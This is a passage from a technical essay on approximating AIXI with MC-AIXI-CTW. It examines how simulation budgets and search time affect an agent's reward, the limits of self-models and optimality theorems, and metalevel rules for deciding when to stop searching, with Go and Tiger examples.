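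The large budget did fix AIμ's failure to find the large reward. In the 2016 thesis, AIμ missed it with $C=0.01$ and 600 simulations. In the 2017 study, AIμ found it with the same $C$, 10,000 simulations and a geometric factor of 0.6 or more. The horizon had also grown from 6 to 10, which makes a random action sequence three times as likely to collect the reward. Even so, the search caused AIμ's short-sighted play in the earlier experiment, since at that experiment's discount factor of 0.99 the large reward was worth far more.

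### Better models with the same kind of planner

After MC-AIXI-CTW, much of the work on approximating AIXI went into richer environment models. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) kept rhoUCT as the planner and changed what the context trees can use to make predictions. In the paper's agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, a branch can depend on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the history instead of on one recent bit.

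Asking questions about the history removes some of the limits of suffix trees. The question "Was there a reward 30 cycles ago?" is enough to predict a reward that comes every 30 cycles. A pattern that depends only on the bit ten places back needs one question instead of a suffix tree with 1,024 leaves.

Someone has to supply suitable questions, and a long list makes the model too slow to use. The agent therefore first selects the questions that help predict rewards. It draws many random subsets of the list, discards the questions in each subset that don't affect the predictions, and keeps those that remain often enough. The selection gives extra weight to rare rewards, because an ordinary method might discard a question that matters only in a few important cases.

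A shorter list of questions also reduces the computation needed for planning. The answers form the agent's state, and the model predicts each bit of the next state and reward with a separate context tree, using the previous state, the action and the bits already predicted. With 20 questions, 2 action bits and 4 reward bits, one simulated cycle requires 828 node updates. With 10 questions it requires 273, so the agent could run about three times as many simulations in the same time, not counting the time spent answering the questions.

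Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks, a much more complex task than the small games used to test MC-AIXI-CTW. They called the agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time. They also noted that their model could work with planning algorithms other than rhoUCT.

Its successor changed how the agent chooses actions. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, presented DynamicHedgeAIXI, which can accept new models from a human while it is running. Each model comes with a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The agent chooses

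$$a_t=\arg\max_a\sum_i \hat w_{t,i}\,Q_i(h,a)$$

where $\hat w_{t,i}$ is the current weight of model $i$. $Q_i(h,a)$ is the total reward that this model predicts up to the horizon if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows the model's policy.

AIXI's equation maximizes over actions at every future cycle, but this formula maximizes only over the present action. Later actions come from the supplied policies, so the agent doesn't have to search a tree of alternatives for them. The published algorithm takes no simulation budget as input. An implementation must still compute the predicted rewards, and if it does so by sampling, the number of samples affects only the accuracy of those predictions. If none of the policies includes a good later action, more samples cannot add it.

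The weights depend on how well each model has predicted the rewards so far. A new model has no record, so it starts as though it had predicted past rewards as well as the agent's combined model, adjusted by a prior weight. It can therefore gain influence quickly if it predicts better. In the epidemic experiments, Yang-Zhao and colleagues found that the agent adapted quickly to new models that improved its performance.

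Computing resources still limit how many models this agent can keep. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect the collection to grow until resources run out, after which each new model has to replace an old one. The algorithm receives the set of available models as an input in each cycle, so the choice of which model to drop happens outside it.

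## Can the agent's model represent the cost of its own simulations?

MC-AIXI-CTW's environment model cannot represent how the number of simulations the agent runs affects its reward. If searching reduces reward, the agent can learn how much reward it gets with its current budget, but it cannot predict how much it would get with a different one. This limit follows from the definition of an environment, so more experience would not remove it.

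### What a prediction can depend on

An environment assigns probabilities to percepts, given a sequence of actions. Suppose an agent would move left whether it ran 500 simulations or 25,000. The environment model receives the same history and action in both cases, so it returns the same probabilities for the next percept. It can predict different percepts for two budgets only if they lead to different actions.

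The same restriction applies to AIXI, even though its mixture includes every computable environment. The number of simulations $N$ is neither an action nor a percept, so no program in the mixture can make rewards depend on it.

Suppose that in the real world the next percept has probability $\mu(x\mid h,a,N)$, which depends on the history $h$, the action $a$ and the budget $N$. If the experimenter keeps $N$ at 500, then

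$$\mu_{500}(x\mid h,a)=\mu(x\mid h,a,500)$$

is an ordinary environment, and the agent can learn it like any other. Each budget produces an environment of this kind, and an agent with a fixed budget only ever encounters one of them. To choose a budget, it would have to compare several.

Adding a clock to the observations would not solve this. If search times varied, the agent could learn that rewards are lower after long searches, but it would still have no action that shortens a search.

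Varying the budget could mislead the agent. In Tiger, the one-step planner would open a door early, after a single report, in 31 percent of cases with 500 simulations and in 0.03 percent with 25,000. If an experimenter switched between these budgets, nearly all of the agent's experience of opening doors early would come from short searches. Context-tree weighting only counts which percepts followed which histories and actions. If long searches made the gold less valuable, the model would therefore learn to expect more valuable gold after an early opening, and the agent would plan as though opening early had caused the difference.

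### A version of Tiger in which searching costs points

In an invented variant of Tiger, the gold, normally worth 10 points, loses 1 point for every second the agent searches before opening the door, and the other rules stay the same. Veness and colleagues measured 10.6 seconds per move for 25,000 simulations, so the gold would be worth −0.6 points at that budget. With 500 simulations, a search would take about 0.2 seconds and the gold would be worth about 9.8 points.

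The table gives rough averages for a one-step planner that knows the rules, including the reward from the gold at the planner's own budget. These averages are based on the same kind of error rates as the earlier Tiger calculation.

| Simulations per move | Search time | Gold pays | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 s | 9.8 | −0.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 s | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| 25,000 | 10.6 s | −0.6 | −1.0 |

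With 500 simulations, the planner often opens a door too early. With 25,000, its estimates are much more accurate, but the gold is no longer worth having. Even perfect play would average only −0.95 per cycle. The best strategy would be to listen until one door is five reports ahead and then open it, because opening it loses 0.6 points, which is slightly better than losing 1 point to hear another report.

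If MC-AIXI-CTW played this game with 25,000 simulations per move, it would learn that the gold gives a reward of −0.6, just as it learns that the tiger gives a penalty of 100. It might act well on that knowledge. But it could not discover that a two-second search would earn more, because its only actions are listening and opening a door, and it has no experience of the gold's reward after a shorter search.

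Random exploration would not supply that evidence. In the published algorithm, the agent runs its search before deciding whether to follow the result or explore, so the gold loses value either way. A program that skipped the search before random moves would sometimes receive the full 10 points. Its model would then predict a mixture of the two rewards, but could not connect the difference to the search.

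### Changing the budget after learning

Changing the budget after learning did no harm in the published experiments, because the games did not advance while the agent searched.

In the invented game, an agent that had learned with 500 simulations would expect 9.8 points from the gold. If it then used 25,000 simulations, it would still open a door after two matching reports, expecting an average of 6.5 points but getting −3.6. Its reward would average about −1.7 per cycle, which is worse than listening forever. If the agent kept learning, new rewards would correct the model, but this could take a long time because the counting rule in the context trees weights old and recent observations equally.

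The agent might never detect a change in the other direction. If the experimenter reduced the budget from 25,000 simulations to 500, the gold would become valuable, but an agent that had learned with the larger budget would rarely open a door, and listening would not reveal the change. The agent could keep passing up nearly 10 points.

A faster computer would cause the same problem even if $N$ stayed the same, because the loss depends on how many seconds the search takes. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold per year if recent trends in hardware and algorithms continued. If search times fell at that rate, 25,000 simulations would take about 0.7 seconds after two years. The gold would then yield 9.3, while the old model would still predict −0.6.

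### How the planner treats later decisions

The planner must also assume something about how the agent will act in later cycles. Expectimax assumes that every later decision will be optimal, and rhoUCT approaches this assumption as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Rollouts usually choose later actions at random. Neither assumption describes an agent that will run $N$ simulations before each later decision.

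Within the search tree, the assumption lies somewhere in between, because a node's average includes simulations that tried poor actions. If the agent reaches the situation that node represents, it will run $N$ new simulations and take the action that looks best. The estimate can therefore be too low, whereas exact expectimax would overestimate what an agent with a limited budget can achieve.

For example, suppose an agent has to choose between two rooms. The first gives 6 points for certain. The second has a lock that gives 10 points for the right sequence of eight left or right moves, which the agent has to find by searching its model. An exact planner values the second room at 10 points because it assumes that the agent will find the sequence. A planner that relies on random rollouts values it at about 0.04 points, since only one sequence in 256 is right. If the agent's actual budget lets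 it find the sequence 40 percent of the time, the second room is worth 4 points, and the agent should choose the first. If a larger budget raised the success rate to 80 percent, the second room would be better.

The learned rollout rule from the Cheese Maze comes closer to the agent's real behavior because it imitates actions that the planner chose with its actual budget. But the rule only affects the rollouts, and the planner still uses UCB inside the search tree.

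### Self-AIXI and its self-model

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them. It has a model of the environment, $\xi$, and a model of its own behavior, $\zeta$. In each cycle it takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_a V_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

where $V_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent maximizes only over its present action and averages over all later ones.

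The self-model is a weighted mixture of policies. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, a policy gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well. Hutter had suggested a similar starting point in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which was to treat the agent's actions as random variables and give them a universal prior as well.

In the example with the two rooms, suppose the self-model initially gives equal weight to two policies, one that opens the lock in 90 percent of attempts and one that opens it in 30 percent. After one success and two failures, the second policy has 94 percent of the weight. The agent then expects to succeed about a third of the time, so it values the room with the lock at 3.3 points and chooses the certain 6 instead. It has lowered its estimate of its own ability without knowing how many simulations it runs.

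In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe Self-AIXI as an extreme form of a common technique. Many programs run a computationally intensive tree search, train a model to imitate the resulting decisions, and use that model to narrow later searches. Self-AIXI leaves out the search. Wyeth and colleagues add that people may plan similarly, since we make plans without being certain what we will do later.

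A program based on Self-AIXI would still need a computational budget. Self-AIXI's definition averages over every possible future, which takes too long to compute exactly. A program could sample futures from $\xi$ and $\zeta$ without building a search tree, but someone would have to decide how many samples to draw. Drawing four times as many samples would halve the typical sampling error.

The self-model does not represent the time or computation this sampling takes. It predicts actions from histories, while the environment model predicts percepts from histories and actions, and neither takes the number of samples as an input. If sampling delayed the agent in the invented Tiger game, Self-AIXI could learn how well it usually plays and how much reward the gold gives, but it could not learn that taking fewer samples would make the gold more valuable.

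### When self-prediction goes wrong

An agent that replaces planning with self-prediction may also never act as well as an exact planner, even if it learns to predict itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses agents that plan their next $k$ actions and use a self-model for the rest. Self-AIXI plans only one action, and the paper proves that it does not always converge to AIXI.

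The chain environment from AIXIjs illustrates how an agent could get stuck (this is not the paper's own proof). There, the agent can take 4 points and return to the start, or take the other action six times in a row for 1,000. Suppose the agent has always taken the 4 points, and its self-model predicts that it would continue along the chain with a probability of only 0.1 at each later step. Over six cycles, starting the sequence adds an expected

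$$1{,}000\times 0.1^5=0.01$$

points and costs the 4 points available now. The agent therefore never starts.

The self-model wrongly predicts what the agent would do at the end of the chain. With one step left, the agent would compare 1,000 points with 4 and continue. But it never gets that far, so it never observes that choice. If the self-model gave each later step a probability above 0.33, the agent would start the chain and could learn what it does at the end. An agent that planned all six actions itself would not depend on the self-model, though a longer chain could cause the same problem for it.

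Catt and colleagues argued in 2023 that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. Wyeth and colleagues identified gaps in this argument. One is that it assumes the self-model's candidates include Self-AIXI's own policy, but the 2023 paper did not construct a set of policies for which this is true.

A model that represents the cost of its own simulations is hard to construct because the agent's policy depends on predictions about itself. For example, if a program is told whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, and prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, any definite answer will be wrong.

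Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that use the oracle. For the contrary program, it answers 1 or 0 with equal probability, so neither answer is wrong. They use the oracle to construct a set of policies that includes Self-AIXI. They leave open another assumption of the 2023 argument, about how the agent would behave in situations it does not normally reach, such as the one in which the agent in the chain fails.

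*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the 2023 assumptions unjustified and instead adds random exploration to Self-AIXI. The modified agent takes the action it considers best with probability $1-\tau$ and otherwise picks one at random. The paper proves that, in the long run, this agent performs within a chosen margin of the optimum.

Exploration would eventually help in the chain. If the agent occasionally reached the last step by chance, it would see itself take the 1,000 points. Its self-model would improve for that position, making the previous step more attractive, and so on back to the start. This could take a very long time. If a tenth of all actions are random and the rest return the agent to the start, it has a 1 in 3.2 million chance of taking the first five steps in a row.

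One of the two main constructions in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* limits how programs may use an oracle. This rules out planning over an infinite horizon, so the agent has to plan a finite number of steps, $k$. Computation therefore affects how the agent is defined, but $k$ is still fixed in advance, and the agent has no estimate of how much computation a larger $k$ would require.

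### What the optimality theorems assume

Veness and colleagues prove two theorems about long-run performance, but neither accounts for the time the agent spends planning. One extends FAC-CTW's guarantee from predicted percepts to predicted values. Under the same conditions, the value FAC-CTW predicts for any fixed policy approaches the policy's true value. The bound on the total error grows with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon makes the bound eight times as large.

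A policy in this theorem is any rule that selects an action for each history. RhoUCT with 500 simulations is such a rule if its random numbers are fixed. FAC-CTW could therefore learn to predict how well the agent performs with its real budget. The planner does not use FAC-CTW this way, because it evaluates each action using its own assumptions about later decisions.

The other theorem applies to the same kind of environment, provided that the agent can recover from every mistake. In such environments, an agent that maximizes expected reward over its entire remaining life is self-optimising, meaning that its average reward approaches the best possible average as its lifetime grows.

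*The New AI* states the condition more generally, saying that a Bayesian agent is self-optimising for a class of environments whenever some policy is self-optimising for the whole class. AIXI's class is too broad for any such policy to exist. Aslanides explains that a Bayesian agent may eventually conclude that its current policy is good enough and that further exploration is not worthwhile.

The theorem assumes that the agent finds the exact maximum in every cycle and looks ahead to the end of its life. In a run of 25,000 cycles, the remaining life averages about 12,500 cycles, roughly a thousand times the horizon of 12 used in the 4 × 4 Grid. The calculation also takes no time in the theorem, since the environment responds only to the chosen action.

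Veness and colleagues use this theorem and the UCT convergence result to argue that MC-AIXI-CTW is self-optimising. They acknowledge that the argument "isn't completely rigorous". The theorem requires a countable set of models, while the counting rule in FAC-CTW averages over uncountably many probabilities. A fixed budget leaves another gap, because UCT converges only if the number of simulations at each decision grows without limit, and running the agent longer adds more decisions with 500 simulations each.

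Even an agent that satisfied the theorem could have a poor simulation budget. In the invented Tiger game, the best possible average with 25,000 simulations per move is −0.95, so an agent that approached this average would count as self-optimising. That standard compares the agent only with other policies in the same environment, where the gold always gives a reward of −0.6. The higher reward available with 5,000 simulations is not part of the comparison because it belongs to a different environment.

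### AIXI as a standard of optimality

Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as an optimality notion rather than a practical algorithm. They compare it to the minimax principle in game theory, under which a player chooses the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Such principles define the best behavior when computation is not an issue, and they can help researchers design practical programs. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) likewise describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

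This is a good defense when searching affects nothing except the agent's choice of action. Minimax defines the best move in any chess position. No computer can work it out for the full game, but programs that approximate it play very well. For the same reason, AIXI does not need a simulation budget to define the best action in the original Tiger game, where the tiger and the gold stay where they are while the agent searches.

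The defense is weaker when searching itself affects the outcome, because a program that approximates AIXI more closely can then earn less reward. A chess player who runs out of time loses, even if they then find the best move. In the invented Tiger game, an exact calculation for a horizon of five cycles would have to cover about $8.5\times10^{15}$ paths. If each path took as long as one simulation, the search would last about 115,000 years and the gold would lose 3.6 trillion points.

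*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) makes a stronger claim. It calls AIXI a gold standard for practical AI programs and argues that the theory reduces the conceptual problems of AI to purely computational ones. But when searching affects rewards, choosing the best budget is also a conceptual problem, because one must first define what it means to act well when thinking takes time. One answer could be to rank programs, including their budgets, by the reward they earn on a particular computer. AIXI's definition ranks policies instead, so it doesn't distinguish between programs that follow the same policy at very different speeds.

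Some versions of AIXI take computation into account without modeling how much the agent's own simulations use. AIXItl limits how long its candidate programs may run in each cycle, and someone outside the agent sets that limit. *The New AI* describes a version that uses the Speed Prior, which gives less weight to data that would take longer to compute. This makes slow environments seem less likely to the agent, but it does not penalize the agent for the computation its own searches use.

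### Agents that are part of their environment

Another approach is to make the agent's computation part of the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a small machine that runs inside a larger environment. The environment's rules carry out each step of the agent's computation. The paper contrasts this kind of agent with AIXI, which has no computational limits and cannot be computed.

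One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to the states of their eight neighbors. These simple rules are enough to simulate any computer. Every step of a program in this world is also a step of the world, so the program cannot pause the world while it computes.

The example also shows how delay makes prediction harder. After one step, a cell's state depends on 9 cells of the original grid. After two steps it depends on 25, and after 100 steps it can depend on 40,401. The longer an agent computes before acting, the more of the outside world can affect its situation.

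Lewandowski and colleagues argue that explicit limits on an agent can be ad hoc. A fixed simulation budget is one such limit, because an experimenter could double $N$ without changing anything else in the theory. In their model, the size of the machine limits its memory and computing capacity, and the environment is always larger than any agent inside it.

The paper does not use this model to choose a search budget. Its agents maximize "interactivity" instead of an external reward. Interactivity measures how well an agent keeps adapting by learning new predictions. The paper proves that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. In the experiments, deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as their capacity grew, while deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain it.

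*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes each hypothesis a "universe", a program that produces the agent's actions and percepts together. Such a program could represent how much the agent loses by searching, because it could include the agent's planner, its simulation budget, and a rule that lowers the value of the gold with every second of search. Different universes could contain different budgets, so an agent could infer from its experience which budget it probably has.

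The agent still could not set its simulation budget, because it only chooses actions. The paper's agents also treat their own actions as evidence about the world. If someone outside varied the budget in the invented Tiger game, an agent that opened a door after a single report would take this as evidence that its search had been short and the gold was still valuable. This prediction could be accurate, but the search is already over by the time the agent opens the door.

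## Could the agent choose its own number of simulations?

An agent could choose its own number of simulations by asking before each one whether the likely improvement in its choice is worth the computing time. Researchers call this metalevel control. The metalevel decision is which computation to run next, or whether to stop and act, while the object-level decision is which action to take. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to two papers from 1968, one of which proposed it for chess programs.

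Several game programs now vary how much they search from move to move, and they play better as a result. Their designers supply either a penalty for searching or a rule for when to stop, but MC-AIXI-CTW has neither.

### What is one more simulation worth?

In the earlier example, ten simulations gave "left" an average return of 2.0 and "right" an average of 1.8 over 4 visits. Suppose the planner expects the next return from "right" to be 3 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. A return of 3 would raise the average for "right" to 2.04, so the agent would switch and gain 0.04. A return of 1 would lower it to 1.64, and the agent would go left as before. The simulation is therefore worth

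$$0.4\times(2.04-2.0)+0.6\times 0=0.016$$

If it costs less than 0.016, the planner should run it. Otherwise the agent should go left now.

The general formula for the value of a computation $c$ is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb E\bigl[\max_a \hat V'(ha)\bigr]-\max_a \hat V(ha)$$

where $\hat V$ is the planner's estimate now and $\hat V'$ is its estimate after the computation. Only results that could change the decision add to this value. For example, suppose another simulation of "left" would return 1 or 3 with equal probability. Even a return of 1 would leave its average at 1.86, still above 1.8, so simulating "left" is worth nothing.

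UCB, rhoUCT's selection rule, does not make this calculation. Hay and colleagues point out that in bandit problems, unlike in planning, every trial has a real payoff. A simulated loss does not reduce the agent's actual reward, so a planner can more freely test actions that look bad. UCB also has no rule for when to stop simulating.

The example treats the averages as true values, although an average of five returns is unreliable. It takes the probability of 0.4 as given, but a program would have to estimate it. It also assumes that the returns from "right" keep the same distribution, but in rhoUCT that distribution changes as the tree grows.

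Finally, it assumes that the agent acts immediately after this simulation, which can make it stop too early. Suppose "right" averaged 1.7 instead, with a 0.35 probability that the next return is 3. A single 3 would raise the average only to 1.96, so one simulation is worth nothing and the rule stops. Two 3s in a row would raise it to 2.13. This has a probability of about 0.12, so the option to run two simulations is worth about 0.016.

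*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the same problem in deciding whether to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not give enough confidence that staying is safe, but two or more could. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" rule that considers any number of further simulations, provided they all test the same action. In trials with 25 actions, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule and the other rules they tested over a wide range of penalties for computation.

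### Where does the price come from?

The value of 0.016 doesn't tell the planner what to do until it has a price to compare it with. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, separates two problems that differ on this point. With a fixed budget, the planner tries to make the best final choice using at most a given amount of computation. With a price $\lambda$ per unit of computation, it minimizes

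$$\mathbb E[L+\lambda K]$$

where $L$ is the loss from choosing a worse action than the best one, and $K$ is the amount of computation used. It stops when no available computation is worth more than it costs. MC-AIXI-CTW's experiments belong to the first type.

A price can imply a maximum number of simulations. Hay and colleagues work this out for a choice between an action of known value and one that either succeeds (worth 1) or fails (worth 0), when every success rate is equally likely at the start. If each simulation costs $c$, the best possible rule runs at most

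$$\frac{1}{4c}-3$$

simulations. A price of 0.001 gives a limit of 247, and a price of 0.0005 gives 497, close to MC-AIXI-CTW's learning budget of 500. Unlike that budget, the rule can stop much earlier when the evidence is clear. In some other problems, the best rule has no maximum at all, though it always stops eventually.

In the invented Tiger game, where the gold loses a point for every second of search, someone who knows the rules can calculate how much each simulation reduces the reward. Since 25,000 simulations take 10.6 seconds, each one reduces it by about 0.0004 points if the agent then finds the gold, and by nothing if the agent listens or opens the tiger's door. The environment model can't be used to calculate this reduction because the number of simulations is not one of its inputs.

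Even a correct average for the value lost to computing would describe this game only roughly. Computing lowers the value of the gold here, and Tuisov's definition excludes problems where computing changes the outside world.

### Stopping rules in Go

In tournament games, the clock creates a price, since a second spent on one move is not available for later ones. Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested ways of dividing a fixed total time among the moves of a game. Their most successful rule, STOP, ends a search when the second-most-visited move is unlikely to catch up with the most-visited one. After $n$ simulations, it stops if

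$$n\cdot\frac{t_{\text{left}}}{t_{\text{spent}}}\cdot p<v_1-v_2$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the visit counts of these two moves. The left side estimates how many of the remaining simulations will go to the second move, and $p$ is the assumed share.

Suppose the program has run 700 of about 1,000 simulations, and the two moves have 450 and 200 visits. With $p=1$, the second move could still gain 300 visits, which is more than the gap of 250, so the search continues. With $p=0.4$, its estimated gain is only 120 visits, so the search stops.

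Baier and Winands tested the rule in 13 × 13 Go against the program GNU Go, with 30 seconds per game for their own program, Orego:

| How Orego used its time | Games won |
|---|---|
| Remaining time divided by expected number of remaining moves | 25.5% |
| The same, stopping when the most-visited move cannot change | 25.3% |
| The same stopping rule, with longer planned searches | 36.7% |
| Longer planned searches, stopping when a change is unlikely ($p=0.4$) | 39.1% |
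| Fixed time per move, about 30 seconds per game in total | 27.6% |

Stopping early did not help by itself, because the saved time accumulated until late in the game. It helped when the program also allotted more time to each search from the start, because many would end early. With a fixed time per move, Orego needed 63 percent more time (49 seconds per game) to win about as often as it did with the best version of STOP.

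The rule also worked in other games. A program using STOP beat the same program without it in 65.0 percent of games in Connect-4, 58.2 percent in Breakthrough and 54.8 percent in Othello. Baier and Winands supplied the time limits and tuned the settings by hand, using hundreds of test games or more, so Orego did not learn the value of its time.

MC-AIXI-CTW could not adopt STOP unchanged, because STOP assumes that the program plays the most-visited move, while RhoUCT returns the action with the highest average. In the earlier example, "left" had 6 visits and "right" had 4 after ten simulations. With one simulation remaining, "right" could not catch up in visits, so STOP would end the search even with $p=1$. But the eleventh simulation raised the average for "right" enough to change the choice.

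Hay and colleagues used the value of a simulation more directly. They modified a Go program called Pachi to estimate an upper bound on this value for each possible first move. If every bound fell below a threshold, the program played its move and saved the unused simulations for later in the game. Ideally, the threshold would equal the value of one more simulation in a future search. They doubted that anyone could estimate this accurately, so they chose $10^{-6}$ after playing calibration games.

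With 10,000 simulations per move on a 9 × 9 board, the modified program won 64 percent of its games against ordinary UCT. Each experiment had 1,000 games, so the result is unlikely to be luck. The advantage was smaller with much lower or higher budgets. Early stopping may not explain the whole advantage, because the modified program also differed in how it chose which first moves to simulate.

### Can a program learn when to stop?

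In *Learning to Stop*, Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognize when more search would not help. They had found that in 19 × 19 Go, with 6,400 simulations per move, 62 percent of positions needed only one simulation to find the move the full search would choose, or one about as good. On average, positions needed 692.

The main experiments used NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures. The training data came from 20,000 games that the program played against itself. One network receives the position before the search begins and can cause the program to skip the search. Another receives the position and the results so far, such as visit counts and average values, at set checkpoints. The program stops searching if this second network predicts with high confidence that the choice of move has settled.

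With a maximum of 4,000 simulations per move, the program averaged 1,584 and won 61.4 percent of games against an opponent that always ran 1,600. The networks had moved simulations from easy positions to hard ones.

In a second test, the program could run up to 6,400 simulations and used 2,453 on average. It won 46.5 percent of games against an opponent that always ran 6,400, while an ordinary program with a fixed 2,400 simulations won only 34 percent. Lan and colleagues describe the playing strength as similar to that of the full search, but each test had at least 2,048 games, so 46.5 percent probably reflects a small but real loss of strength.

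The networks learned how likely further search was to improve the choice, but not how much computation that search would take. The designers set the maximum, the checkpoints, the confidence thresholds and how small a difference between moves to ignore.

Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, studied how the value of an action depends on how much the agent will compute later. Their example has two rooms, one with two boxes of money and the other with five. The agent can open only one box. If it can't look inside the boxes first, the rooms are equally good. If it can, the room with five boxes is better because it offers more chances of finding a large sum.

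Suppose each box is equally likely to hold 0 or 10. The static value, calculated as if the agent will do no further computation, is 5 for either room. The dynamic value, calculated as if the agent will learn what every box holds before choosing one, is 7.5 for the first room and about 9.7 for the second. An agent that will run a limited number of simulations after entering should expect something in between. A planner that used these two values could therefore allow for its own later searches without assuming they will be perfect.

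The resulting methods did well in experiments where the designers set the budget. In a small version of peg solitaire, the static method left the fewest pegs on the board when the budget was small. With large budgets, the dynamic method matched the best competing algorithm. Neither method accounts for the computation each simulation uses, and each stops by itself only when no further simulation has any value. Sezener and Dayan add that calculating these values may take so much work that it is worthwhile only when the simulations themselves require a lot of computation.

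In more recent work, agents learn how much to plan. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) is about learned planning budgets in real-time reinforcement learning, where the environment keeps changing while the agent plans. *When to Plan* (2026) is about learning to choose between planning and reacting immediately.

Adaptive search is not always worth the effort. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, investigated several ways of allocating search while training a chess program on a single eight-GPU computer. The final program uses a preset schedule that raises the budget from 300 to 800 visits per move over the course of training.

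Braun's tests of the finished program also show that extra simulations can help less as the budget grows. Its Elo rating was 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first tenfold increase added 469 points and the last only 137, though the largest searches also ran more simulations in parallel, which can weaken play.

### When more planning makes the result worse

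Extra planning can do harm even if it takes no time. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) studies agents that use a learned model of the world to improve a plan step by step. On one task, the success rate peaked at 57.6 percent after 11 rounds of improvement and fell to 35.6 percent after 30, even though the plans were still getting better when evaluated with the model.

A likely reason is that the planner found plans that looked good only because the model was wrong about them. The agent could not detect this by calculating the value of computation from the same model. Tuisov proves that the one-step value of a computation, before subtracting any penalty for computing, is never negative under the agent's own beliefs, because the agent can always ignore the result. An agent that used these beliefs to decide when to stop could therefore keep planning while its real performance fell.

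The published MC-AIXI-CTW experiments don't show such a decline, even though the models were imperfect. The risk is probably greatest early in learning, when the context trees have little data. An agent could detect a decline only by comparing the rewards it actually received after short and long searches.

### Doesn't deciding how long to think also take time?

A planner that calculates the value of every simulation has less time to run simulations. It could decide how much time to spend on this calculation, but that decision would also take time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes the result as an infinite regress of reasoning problems that require more and more computation.

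The first level is already difficult. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that dividing limited thinking time among several possible actions is NP-hard, even when evaluating each action is extremely simple. This means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

In the simple success-or-failure problem of Hay and colleagues, a program can calculate the best rule in time proportional to $1/c^2$, where $c$ is the penalty for each simulation. When $c$ is 0.001, the calculation takes on the order of a million steps, and the resulting rule controls at most 247 simulations. The calculation is worthwhile if each simulation is slow or the decision is very important, but not if a simulation takes less than a millisecond.

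The usual reply is to control the search with a fixed rule that takes little computation and that the program does not try to optimize during play. STOP, for example, only has to compare two visit counts with an estimate of the remaining simulations. If a program made this check every 50 simulations, and each check took as long as a simulation, the checks would add only 2 percent to the search time. They would save time overall if they shortened the average search by slightly more than that.

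This answers the practical objection, because one can test whether a program plays better with the rule than without it. The test should include the time the rule takes. Baier and Winands's test does, because their program played under a time limit. Lan and colleagues report savings in numbers of simulations, which leaves out the time their extra networks take to run.

The regress ends because the designer chooses the top-level rule. The designer no longer sets the length of every search, but still chooses a threshold, a computation penalty or a value of $p$. Learning one of these from experience would require another rule for how to learn it.

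### What would MC-AIXI-CTW need?

To learn how search time affects its rewards, MC-AIXI-CTW would have to treat searching as an action in its environment. A designer could divide each search into short blocks and add a "continue" action that runs another block. Any other action would end the search. Each percept would include the elapsed time, and the environment would have to keep running during the search. The agent could then learn the effect of search time after enough searches of different lengths.

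In the invented Tiger game, a block of 500 simulations would take about 0.2 seconds and reduce the value of the gold by 0.2 points. Every "continue" would also fill part of the agent's memory. A cycle of Tiger takes 11 bits, two for the action and nine for the percept, so a context tree of depth 96 covers fewer than nine cycles. After nine blocks, which take less than two seconds, the model could no longer use the reports the agent heard before the search began. A search of 25,000 simulations would take fifty blocks. A deeper tree would extend the memory but slow every simulation.

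The planning horizon would also cover less time. In Tiger, the horizon is five cycles, so if the agent chose "continue" in all of them, the plan would cover only about one second.

In the original Tiger game, nothing moves while the agent searches, so by choosing "continue" the agent would lose only the reward it could have earned in that cycle, which is about 1 point under the best policy. The reward lost per simulation would then depend on whether the designer had put 50 or 5,000 simulations in a block. If the environment moved at its own speed, the computer's speed would determine how many simulations fit into a cycle.

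Even an agent that had learned that the gold loses value during search would not predict any benefit from searching longer. In an imagined future, "continue" brings no new report about the tiger, so the model's beliefs stay the same while the gold loses value. Expectimax also calculates values as if every later choice will be optimal, which leaves nothing for another block of search to improve. An exact planner would therefore never choose "continue" over opening the door now.

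One solution would be to include the planner's current averages in the percept. The model could then learn that opening a door tends to go badly when the averages are close, and that another block of simulations often separates them. But the model would have more bits to predict in every simulated cycle, so each simulation would take longer.

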